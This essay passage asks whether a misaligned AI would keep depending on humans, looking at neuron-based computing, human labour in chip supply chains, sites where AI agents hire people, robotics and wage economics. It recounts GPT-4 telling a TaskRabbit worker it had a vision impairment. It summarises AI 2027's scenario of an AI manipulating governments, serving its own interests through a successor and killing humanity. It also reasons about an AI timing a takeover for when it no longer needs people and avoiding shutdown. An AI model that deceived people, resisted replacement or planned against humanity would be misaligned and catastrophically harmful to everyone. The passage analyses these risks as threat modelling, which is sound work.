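A 2025 follow-up study compared the cultures with three standard learning algorithms, giving each about the same amount of play, and the cultures improved faster. This is probably the most interesting result for anyone hoping to find a use for neurons, since it concerns how much they learn from little experience as well as how little power they use. Software can make up the difference by playing far more games.

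Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained machine, the CL1, in 2025 for about $35,000. It keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, and a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts. In early 2026 *New Scientist* reported that an independent developer, Sean Cole, had used one to make about 200,000 neurons play the shooting game *Doom* after roughly a week of work. The neurons did better than random play but far worse than a competent human. Ordinary software turned the game into pulses and the cells' firing into moves, so it is hard to say how much of the play came from the neurons.

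FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids, small balls of brain tissue, to researchers over the internet. In 2024 it described a system of 16 organoids with about 10,000 neurons and eight electrodes each. The company had used more than 1,000 organoids in three years. At first they lived for a few hours, but after the company improved their fluid supply, the best lasted around 100 days.

University groups call this field organoid intelligence, a name that Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2023. Their plan was to go from organoids of about 50,000 cells to ones of 10 million. Size is a problem because an organoid has no blood supply, and cells in the middle of a large one starve. What organoids have done so far is modest:

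- In 2023 a team at Indiana University played one recordings of eight people saying Japanese vowels. A conventional program read its responses and identified the speaker 78 percent of the time, up from 51 percent before two days of training.
- In 2025 the Johns Hopkins group found that organoids develop changes in their connections and gene activity that brains need for learning and memory.
- In 2026 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz trained organoids made from mouse cells to balance a virtual pole. The organoids reached the target in 46 percent of training cycles when an algorithm chose the training signals, against about 4.5 percent when the signals were random. They lost the skill after a 45-minute rest.

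FinalSpark says that living neurons use a million times less energy than digital processors. This may be true of the cells alone, but it leaves out the incubators, pumps and amplifiers. The CL1 uses about 30 watts for at most 800,000 neurons, or roughly 40 microwatts each. A human brain uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, or about a quarter of a nanowatt each. The CL1 therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain, or more.

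### Whole people or only their cells

That last comparison is an argument for keeping people whole. A body is very good at keeping neurons alive. It feeds them, cools them and fights off infection on 80 watts, and its brain already has a structure that no organoid has. An AI that wanted a large amount of working neural tissue this year could find it only in human brains.

However, the advantage depends on the current state of the equipment, and most of the CL1's power goes to things that engineers could share among many more cells. If they succeed, the demand for people falls. Laboratories make these neurons by turning a donor's skin or blood cells into stem cells, which they can then multiply and freeze. An AI with a few frozen vials would no longer need the donor or anyone else. It might not need human cells at all, since DishBrain also worked with mouse neurons, although the human ones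 did somewhat better.

If biological computing succeeds, an AI would have a use for human cells but not for whole people. Failure would not make whole people much more useful, because the same difficulties (getting information in and out, and making the tissue do what someone wants) also apply to a brain in a skull. The narrator of "Goliath" believes that the machines leave people a tiny fraction of their brains for dreaming and talking, to keep them happy. An AI that wanted only the tissue would have a reason to grow it without that part.

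## Human labour before machines can maintain themselves

Of the uses proposed for humans, labour is the only one for which AI systems already depend on whole people. An AI model is a file of numbers, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. People build that computer, supply it with power and fix it when it breaks.

### What a failed server needs

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so it needs a steady supply of power and a cooling system that never stops for long. Its computers also fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while Meta was training a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled almost all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but moving the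 work to other machines doesn't repair the broken one.

Suppose one of those chips fails permanently. A technician pulls the server from its rack and swaps the faulty board for a spare. TSMC made the chip on the spare board in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The most advanced of these machines have more than 100,000 parts and make their light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Zeiss makes their mirrors in Germany. The chip's silicon came out of a quartz crucible, and most of the quartz pure enough for such crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, the mines had to stop work.

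People do some of the work at every step, and those people eat, fall ill and drive to work on roads that someone has to mend. An AI that wanted to keep only the people it needed would therefore have to keep farmers, doctors and road crews as well as technicians. There is no good estimate of how many people that would be.

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, a data centre would lose power long before most of its chips failed. A coal-fired power station may have several weeks of coal in its yard, but a storm would eventually bring down a power line. The data centre's batteries would then last for minutes, and its diesel generators usually have fuel for a day or two. Meta's engineers counted 220 faults in the chips or their memory, a rate equal to about 9 percent of the chips a year. Even if every fault were permanent, half the chips would still work after seven years. An AI with its own solar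 panels, batteries and a warehouse of spares might therefore keep a shrinking data centre going for years without people, though it could not replace failed parts once the spares ran out.

### The last few tasks

Self-sufficiency is the point at which AI systems and machines can run, repair and reproduce themselves without human work. To reach it, machines have to do the work at every link in chains like the one above, including producing and repairing the machines themselves.

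The share of work that machines do is a poor measure of how much they depend on people, because production needs every link in the chain. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If machines do 99 percent of the work instantly and people do the last 1 percent at their usual pace, the job gets done 100 times faster. If the people disappear, output falls to zero once stocks run out.

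Long supply chains make the problem worse. If a chain has 1,000 essential tasks and there is a 99.9 percent chance that machines can do each one, the chance that they can do all of them is only about 37 percent, assuming the tasks are independent. Engineers in a 1980 NASA summer study faced this problem when they sketched a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. They thought it could make about nine-tenths of its own mass from lunar soil. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", mainly electronics, which an AI would need most.

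However, an AI would not have to copy the human economy. It could use older, slower chips that simpler equipment can produce, or redesign a product to avoid a step that robots find hard. It needs only one complete set of production methods and can choose the easiest. Self-sufficiency is therefore closer than a count of today's jobs would suggest. Slower chips would be a serious drawback, though, for an AI that wants as much computing as possible.

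An AI might also be wrong about what it needs. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, told an interviewer that life is like "threaded code" and that removing every dependency is very hard. In threaded code, a program consists almost entirely of calls to small shared routines, so deleting one that looks unimportant can break a distant part of the program.

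In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona, for a two-year stay with what the designers thought was everything they needed. Over the next 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, and the bare concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide that would have revealed the cause. A cautious AI could run a similar trial by closing off an industrial region and seeing what failed, but some parts wear out only after decades.

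### Butler and Čapek

The claim that machines will always need people is older than computers. In 1863, Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would evolve until people were to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected them to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, treat them when they were sick and turn their dead into new machines. They would also need people to help them reproduce, a task he thought would "remain always in our hands". He still ended by calling for a war to the death against machines.

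Most of Butler's list still describes the work in a data centre. The word "always" is the weak part, because he gives no reason why a machine could never learn these jobs. By his own account machines were evolving much faster than animals, so one would expect them to learn the jobs they couldn't yet do.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers made of synthetic flesh do the world's farming, factory work and fighting. They can't reproduce, and the method for making them exists in a single manuscript. When the robots surround the factory, the managers inside plan to trade the manuscript for their lives, but then learn that Helena, the manager's wife, has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. In the last act, the robots are dying out and beg him to rediscover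 the method, but he isn't a scientist and can't.

Čapek's robots had automated something like 99.9 percent of the work but still depended on people for the rest. That dependence did not protect anyone, because the robots discovered it too late. They would have gone extinct if Čapek had not had two of them fall in love at the end. A superintelligence would be unlikely to overlook such a dependence, but an AI that was only strong enough to do great damage might.

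### How AI systems hire people

AI systems can already get physical work done by asking or paying people to do it. The most commonly cited early example is a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described when it released the model in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, were testing whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. When it needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher carried out the model's instructions in the browser, so the model did not hire anyone entirely on its own, and the testers found it ineffective at the larger task.

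By 2026 there were websites where AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks in many steps) could hire people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes the best-known one, which the software engineer Alex Liteplo built in a day and a half and launched with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and rates, and agents can search the profiles and post jobs. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists early offers, including collecting a parcel from a post office and, for $100, standing in a crowd with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

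The measured use is small. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on RentAHuman on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them came through channels meant for software, from 28 separate identifiers. That is only a rough guide to how many came from AI agents, because a person can use those channels and a program can use the ordinary website. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25. Requesters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those posts showed no worker. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site that month earned nothing.

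More listings had appeared by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 of them. Only 72, posted under 20 names, had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779. The labels are unreliable, because in February the site had marked every job that came through the software channels as "human". Going by these labels, three-quarters of the agent listings asked for action in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of the human ones. Two rival sites had almost no listings.

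Many people are willing to work for AI. RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, or about a thousand for every listing that YeckehZaare studied. An AI that needed physical work done would therefore have little trouble recruiting people, at least for errands. Nobody repairs high-voltage transformers through such a site, but an AI doesn't need to hire the people who do that kind of work, because energy and technology companies already pay them. Gregory Stock makes this point in Live Science, where he imagines an AI tricking people into building power stations, chip factories and mines for it, then remarks that people are building them anyway.

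RentAHuman's founders say on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that customers have used the service to record people doing household chores, as training data for robots. This work may shorten the period in which machines need human labour.

### What robots can do

Industrial robots are common and reliable, but each does a narrow job in a place designed around it. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new ones in 2024, bringing the total in use to about 4.7 million. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has run a factory for years where robots reportedly build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. People still bring in the parts and fix the machines when they break.

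The work on Butler's list requires robots that can go where people go and handle whatever they find. Several companies are developing humanoids for this, and the market research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Prices have fallen quickly. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised a small model at $5,900, and 1X began taking orders for a household robot, NEO, at $20,000. A human operator can take control of NEO remotely for chores it can't do on its own.

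One of the longest factory trials took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure, the company that makes the robots, reported in November 2025 that they had worked there for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, loading over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The forearm failed more often than any other part. The robots did useful work on a real production line, but they repeated one task in one place. By contrast, replacing a corroded pump means finding the fault, freeing a stuck bolt and improvising if the spare doesn't quite fit.

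Better AI could close much of this gap without any change to the robots, since they largely lack skill. An AI could also do the work of NEO's remote operators. But greater intelligence could not make up for the small number of robots, and every robot the AI added would also need repairs. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that it planned a factory able to produce 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

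### Two accounts of the transition

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how machines might take over physical work. They assume that AI can already do all mental work and ask how fast industry could then grow. In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers, providing designs, plans and expert advice, and they think physical output could grow tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories that build robots can also copy themselves, about once a year at first. The third is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

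People would probably be most useful to an AI in the first stage. It would have more physical work planned than machines could do, and many office workers would be looking for jobs.

How long an AI depends on people is then partly determined by how quickly robot industry doubles. An industry with a thousandth of the capacity that the AI needs must double about ten times, which takes a decade at one doubling a year and less than three months at one a week. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses weekly doubling as one possibility, along with the limits that natural resources might set. All of these rates assume that machines have already taken over the last few tasks that people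 do. Until then, the people doing those tasks limit how fast industry can grow.

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates on a similar story in AI 2027, a scenario they published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States keeps racing China, and a misaligned superintelligence called Agent-5 persuades the government to create special economic zones in 2028. People who have lost their jobs flock to them for very high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of building each factory. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

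In 2029 people realise they are obsolete, although a few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy. The American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a single successor, Consensus-1, which keeps improving human life while it consolidates its power. By early 2030 the factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the brains of the dead for storage.

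A million robots a month is about 22 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2024, and more than 900 times the rate at which manufacturers shipped humanoids in 2025. The scenario compares this build-up to the conversion of factories in the Second World War, when American aircraft production rose about sixteenfold between 1939 and 1944. Growing 22-fold in four years would be somewhat faster, but seems possible with superintelligent planners. If the robots had to be as versatile as humanoids, output would have to double about every four months, far faster than anything in the wartime record.

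If output then doubled every year, the factories would have made about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, or roughly one for every hundred human workers. Because robots don't need to sleep, they could work as many hours as about 130 million people, ten times the number who work in American manufacturing. They could plausibly run an industry that served only machines, if each robot were as capable as a person and together they could do every essential task. AI 2027 does not commit to this particular course of events. The dates are the least certain part, but the order of events, with people useful first and dispensable later, does not depend on them.

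### Deterrence or delay

An AI that depends on people has a strong reason not to harm them. As long as people supply its power and spare parts, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, or at least stop its growth.

If an AI depended on human labour, it would have reason to protect more people than those who do the essential jobs. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI that keeps a small, contented and strictly limited population of caretakers, though he concedes that it could probably build machines to do the same work. An AI that still relied on today's economy could not reduce the population to a small group of workers without damaging that economy. Losing several billion people would do far more damage than the pandemic, when closed factories and sudden changes in demand left carmakers short of chips and caused them to build millions fewer vehicles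 in 2021.

An AI that needed human workers could still deceive or threaten people, or take over their governments, while the factories kept running. In AI 2027, people lose control of the future around the end of 2027, before the zones exist, and their usefulness is one reason the AI treats them so well in the meantime.

The other conclusion is that dependence on people gives the AI only a reason to delay killing them. Suppose it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of surviving if it kills people now, and a 95 percent chance if it does so once it has enough robots. Waiting is better if its chance of staying free and undiscovered until then is more than about one in 95.

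Stock's version of the wait is much longer than the one in AI 2027. He imagines an AI that serves people for a century while robots take over the factories and people forget how to live without machines. It then switches itself off until nearly everyone has starved, and starts up again. Stock doesn't expect this to happen. He assumes the machines would still be almost as good as new, but unattended buildings flood and burn. An AI with enough robots wouldn't need to leave its equipment idle.

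An AI that depends on human labour has reason to wait for robots before acting against people, but only if it expects to be around later. Companies replace their models every few months, so a misaligned model might expect to lose its chance before the robots arrived. In AI 2027, Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and the merger with the Chinese AI removes the last rival. An AI without such advantages might act early despite terrible odds, because it would have no chance after a shutdown.

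The second conclusion is better supported for an AI that is patient, secure and already intent on getting rid of people. Self-sufficiency removes a reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to kill them. In the short summary of AI 2027, the AI releases its weapon once there are enough robots. In the full scenario, people are obsolete in 2029 but survive into 2030, and the AI kills them when it wants the land they live on. The delay could also give people time to discover what the AI intends or to keep some essential work out of its hands.

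The hopeful comparison with bees, which people look after because they pollinate crops, makes more sense in this light. Butler used a version of it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without people by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee. New Zealand farmers' red clover set little seed until 1885, when settlers brought bumblebees from England because they had no substitute for them.

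People use substitutes for bees where they exist. Farmers in parts of Sichuan pollinate their pear trees by hand with brushes, and plant breeders have developed almond trees that can fertilise themselves and need far fewer hives. Being useful has also done little to protect individual bees. American beekeepers often lose 40 percent or more of their colonies in a year and replace them by splitting the surviving colonies.

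Another example in the essay that compared people to bees is an AI that wants a rare orchid. It could build robots to find and collect the plants, hire people to do everything, or let machines search while people dig. The essay suggests that even an AI that chose robots might employ people to train them, much as some workers now train their own replacements. This would make people useful, but only until the robots had learned the job.

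## Comparative advantage and the price of human work

Comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect that there will be other work for a worker who has trained a robot to do her job. Even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade. If this applies to people and AIs, an AI could still have a use for human work long after it stopped needing it.

The argument is about trade, so suppose that AIs respect property, keep their contracts, and pay people for any work, land or energy they provide. We then need to know how much the AIs would pay, and whether a person could live on it.

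### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky doesn't think comparative advantage would protect anyone from a superintelligence, but *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, his article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, has a clear example of how it works. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | 30 of each without trade | 30 of each with trade |
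|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster. But in the time a Freedonian takes to make a hot dog, she could have made 2.25 buns, while a Sylvanian could have made only 1.5. Hot dogs have a lower opportunity cost in Sylvania, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in them. In the last column, Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of its 45 for 30 Freedonian buns. Both countries end up with 30 of each and have worked less.

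The size of Freedonia's lead doesn't change how much Sylvania gains from each swap. If Freedonians became a thousand times faster at everything, they would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog they made, and the same swap would still save Sylvania five hours. But it would save Freedonia only 3.6 seconds. If placing the order and checking the hot dogs took longer than that, Freedonia would do better to make its own.

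The theorem shows that trade can leave both sides better off, but not that either side will have enough. Suppose the Sylvanians need 50 hot dogs and 50 buns to survive and can work for only 60 hours. They would need 83 hours without trade and 75 with trade at the same price, so they starve either way. Yudkowsky notes that the arithmetic also assumes every worker continues to exist, which was not true of most working horses.

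The example also assumes that Sylvania can refuse a bad offer and go back to making its own buns, which requires ovens and wheat fields. A farmer who owns her land can likewise refuse and grow her own food, but someone who owns nothing but her ability to work has to accept the going wage and buy food at the going price. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that someone who will accept an arbitrarily low wage can always find a job, and that comparative advantage can hold even when wages are too low to pay for food. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every kind of work people do.

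### Smith's case for well-paid work

The most popular argument that people would earn a good living anyway comes from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024). Noah Smith, an economics blogger, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He compares it to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals. An AI would be short of compute in the same way that the venture capitalist is short of time. Human brains don't use any compute, so hiring a person frees some of it for a better use.

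Smith illustrates this with an AI doctor. Suppose one gigaflop of compute can provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

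How much the doctor can charge depends on the price of compute. If an AI appointment uses one gigaflop and is worth five human appointments, a fifth of a gigaflop can replace one human appointment. At $2,000 a gigaflop, the replacement costs $400, so the doctor can charge the full $200 that her appointment is worth. If the price fell to $100 a gigaflop, the replacement would cost $20, and she could charge at most $20.

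Smith doesn't expect this to happen, no matter how cheap computers become to make. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for its least valuable jobs keeps rising. If average income reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

Smith does see one serious danger. Only AIs need compute, but people and AIs both need energy and land. If anyone could turn more energy into more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith doubts this is close, because energy is not among the main obstacles to making chips. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Still, when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added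 that it could be read as a case for limiting data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theorem relies on simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed number of workers, that fail in a world of strong AI. A company can't copy the venture capitalist, but it can run another copy of an AI as soon as it has another chip. Smith is right that compute will be finite at any given moment, but a wage that depends on this shortage also depends on how quickly people or machines can add more compute.

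### A wage measured in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens if compute keeps growing without limit. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

X = L + Q ÷ α

X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour, and Q is the compute. α (alpha) is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human work. If α for translation is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for instance, two translators and a computer running at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s do as much as five translators. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work. Even then, α might be so large for some jobs that automating them would be a waste.

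The equation puts a ceiling on wages. An employer who needs one unit of work can hire a person or rent α units of compute. If each unit of compute costs p, the employer will pay a person at most p × α. In jobs that people and AIs both do, competition pushes wages up to the ceiling, because at any lower wage people would be cheaper than compute and employers would bid for them. In jobs that only people do, the wage is below the ceiling, because otherwise employers would have automated the job.

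Comparative advantage still has a place in the model, since people do best by choosing the work that takes the most compute to replace. But the AIs don't specialise. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. An economy can't keep growing unless more and more bottleneck work gets done. If AIs left any kind of bottleneck work to a fixed number of people, those people's limited output would eventually hold back the rest of the economy, so AIs end up doing some of every kind.

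If Freedonia is so large that it always makes some hot dogs for itself, it will trade up to 2.25 buns for each one it gets from Sylvania. At that price, Sylvania needs only 43 hours and 20 minutes and Freedonia needs the same 26 hours as before, so Sylvania gets the whole gain from trade. People who ask whether an AGI would deal with humans sometimes compare humans to ants. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the hopeful answer, that even ants might have something to offer. In Restrepo's model, the ants get a fair price, but that price is what it would cost the AGI to do their work itself.

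Some jobs might never be worth automating. In Fortune's (2026) summary, most human work is not important enough to replace. These jobs would be familiar and perhaps pleasant, but by the argument above they would pay less than the ceiling.

Restrepo also disagrees with Smith about the price of compute. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, each extra unit adds about as much output as the last, so its price in goods settles at a fixed level instead of rising without limit, and wages settle too. In an extended version of the model, AIs also do scientific research, which keeps making each unit of compute more productive. Wages then keep rising, as Smith argues, although total output grows even faster.

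### Eight billion brains against the machines

Labour's share of income is the part of everything an economy earns that goes to workers. In Restrepo's model, workers together can't earn more than the compute that would replace them would earn. If H is the number of workers, this limits their share to

αH ÷ (Q + αH)

If replacing a person takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the lower of Restrepo's two figures for a human brain, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. He puts the total for all the world's computers at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, based on a 2023 estimate. The true figure is now higher, since that equals fewer than half a million of Nvidia's B200 chips, but even ten times as much would be only about 1/8,000 of the human total.

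| Machine compute (FLOP/s) | Compared with all humans | Upper limit on labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1/80,000 | 99.999% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | equal | 50% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 100 times as much | 1% |

The first row sets no real limit. It also doesn't forecast labour's share today, because the model leaves out land and ordinary machinery, and AI can't yet do every job. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019.

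The world's compute would have to double about 23 times to get from the first row to the last. By then machines would earn 99 percent of all income. If their number grew another tenfold, labour's share would fall to about 0.1 percent, but the wage would stay at the price of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The choice of 10¹⁶ for α mostly affects the timing. At 10¹⁵, each row would come three or four doublings sooner.

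Labour's share can therefore fall while wages hold steady or even rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while lowering labour's share, though wages in some industries could fall.

Restrepo goes further and argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Imagine that a representative few thousand workers move to a zone where nobody uses AI and produce what they did before. If their wages in the AI economy were lower than the value of that output, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive market somebody would already have arranged it. So total wages can't have fallen below the old level. The proof works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

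Many people in the group could still lose out. Wages change gradually if a shortage of compute holds up automation, which gives people time to move between jobs, but they can change overnight if automation is waiting for better software. A surgeon's pay might keep rising while surgery is one of the few things AI can't do, then drop to the price of compute once a program can do it. Smith mentions a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages in general collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

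### When algorithms keep improving

Better algorithms lower α by letting a computer do the same work with less compute. Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles above zero for every kind of work, but there is no obvious reason for it to settle near the capacity of a brain. For arithmetic, α is already far below that level, which is why people no longer make a living doing calculations by hand.

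The change can be very fast. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published response to Restrepo, cites an estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45.

Even if α kept falling like that, wages wouldn't necessarily fall towards zero, because the price of compute would change too. If new algorithms halved α for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as many goods, so the wage ceiling, p × α, would stay the same. Labour's share would fall faster, because the machines would produce more while people's earnings stayed the same.

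Wages fall when α drops faster for the work people do than for other work. Suppose an economy always spends half its income on each of two kinds of work, and a new algorithm cuts α by a factor of 100 for the first but leaves it unchanged for the second. The price of compute then rises tenfold. The wage ceiling for the first kind of work falls to a tenth of what it was, and the ceiling for the second rises tenfold. Workers who can switch from the first kind to the second are better off, but those who can't lose up to nine-tenths of their pay.

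Such uneven progress is likely because, as Smith himself observes, AI companies try to automate things that people will pay to have done. Most of those things are jobs that people do now. If the second kind of work were something only machines could do, such as simulating the climate, people would have nothing to switch to.

Thompson and colleagues also consider the model's conclusion that AGI will benefit workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does, because he starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. They add that wages have historically fallen in jobs where machines took over the most expert part. Finally, they question the model's assumption of constant returns, because materials such as rare earths might still limit growth when compute doesn't.

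Some of their objections favour people, at least for a while. They doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, since the yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although improvement in graphics chips has slowed less. They also cite a 2024 study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. And they doubt that compute could ever replace an athlete, because spectators want to see a human struggle. That demand could last as long as people have money to spend on it, but an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to pay to watch.

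### When land is the scarce input

Barnett, who wrote his essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a standard formula in which production also needs land:

output = technology × labourᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ

The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together would double output, but nobody can double the land. In this formula, the wage (the extra output from one more worker) equals a × output ÷ labour. AIs that can do any job count as labour, so building a billion of them has the same effect on wages as adding a billion workers.

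Barnett gives no values for the exponents. Suppose they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and that AI makes the workforce a thousand times larger. If capital and land stay the same, output rises 63-fold and the wage falls by 94 percent. Barnett thinks something like this could happen if companies add AIs much faster than they can build factories, roads and railways. If capital also grows a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold and the wage falls by only half. The fixed supply of land therefore lowers wages slowly in this example, and doubling technology would restore them.

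Barnett expects AI to speed up technological progress, which he thinks could raise wages for many years. He is pessimistic about what happens after discoveries run out. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth has to slow at some point. From then on, each additional AI lowers wages a little, and nothing raises them again.

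Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger limited how far wages could fall. When they fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AIs would remove that limit because they don't need food. As long as a new AI could earn more than its running costs, someone would have a reason to add it, even if a human couldn't live on the same pay.

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years of January 2025, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He didn't calculate these numbers, but he allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with humans, and a period when people don't trust AIs to manage things. His estimates cover only wages, so people could still live well on investments, welfare or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they will.

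### What Restrepo and Barnett disagree about

In both economies, AI can do any job and the number of AIs keeps growing. They differ mainly in what remains scarce. In Restrepo's, compute and human skill are scarce, so a group of workers can always leave and support themselves. In Barnett's, land is also scarce, so AIs could outbid such a group for the fields it would need, just as they could outbid it for food.

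Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the economy needs other finite resources, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, even if wages alone fell. This happens in the earlier example, where a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage but raises the rent on a field about 500 times. Someone who owned a small farm would be rich, but someone who rented a flat and lived on a salary would be in trouble.

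A rough calculation suggests that people and AI chips might be close competitors for land. The land that feeds one person could instead supply about 5,500 watts of solar electricity, enough to run today's AI chips at about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to replace a person, the person is worth slightly more than the chips during working hours. But someone who works 40 of the 168 hours in a week replaces only 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on average, less than half of what the land could support. This calculation leaves out the cost of chips and solar panels, which would favor people, and the cost of housing and everything else a person needs, which would favor chips. It also assumes that land is scarce enough for solar panels and crops to compete for the same fields, which they hardly do at present.

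### Horses and the replies to them

The horse is the standard example of a worker whose labor was no longer worth the cost of its upkeep. The economist Wassily Leontief used it decades ago to warn of what machines might do to human jobs. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, counted almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Over nearly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

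Csorba found that about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that better technology, such as an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun to ride, would have left even fewer horses.

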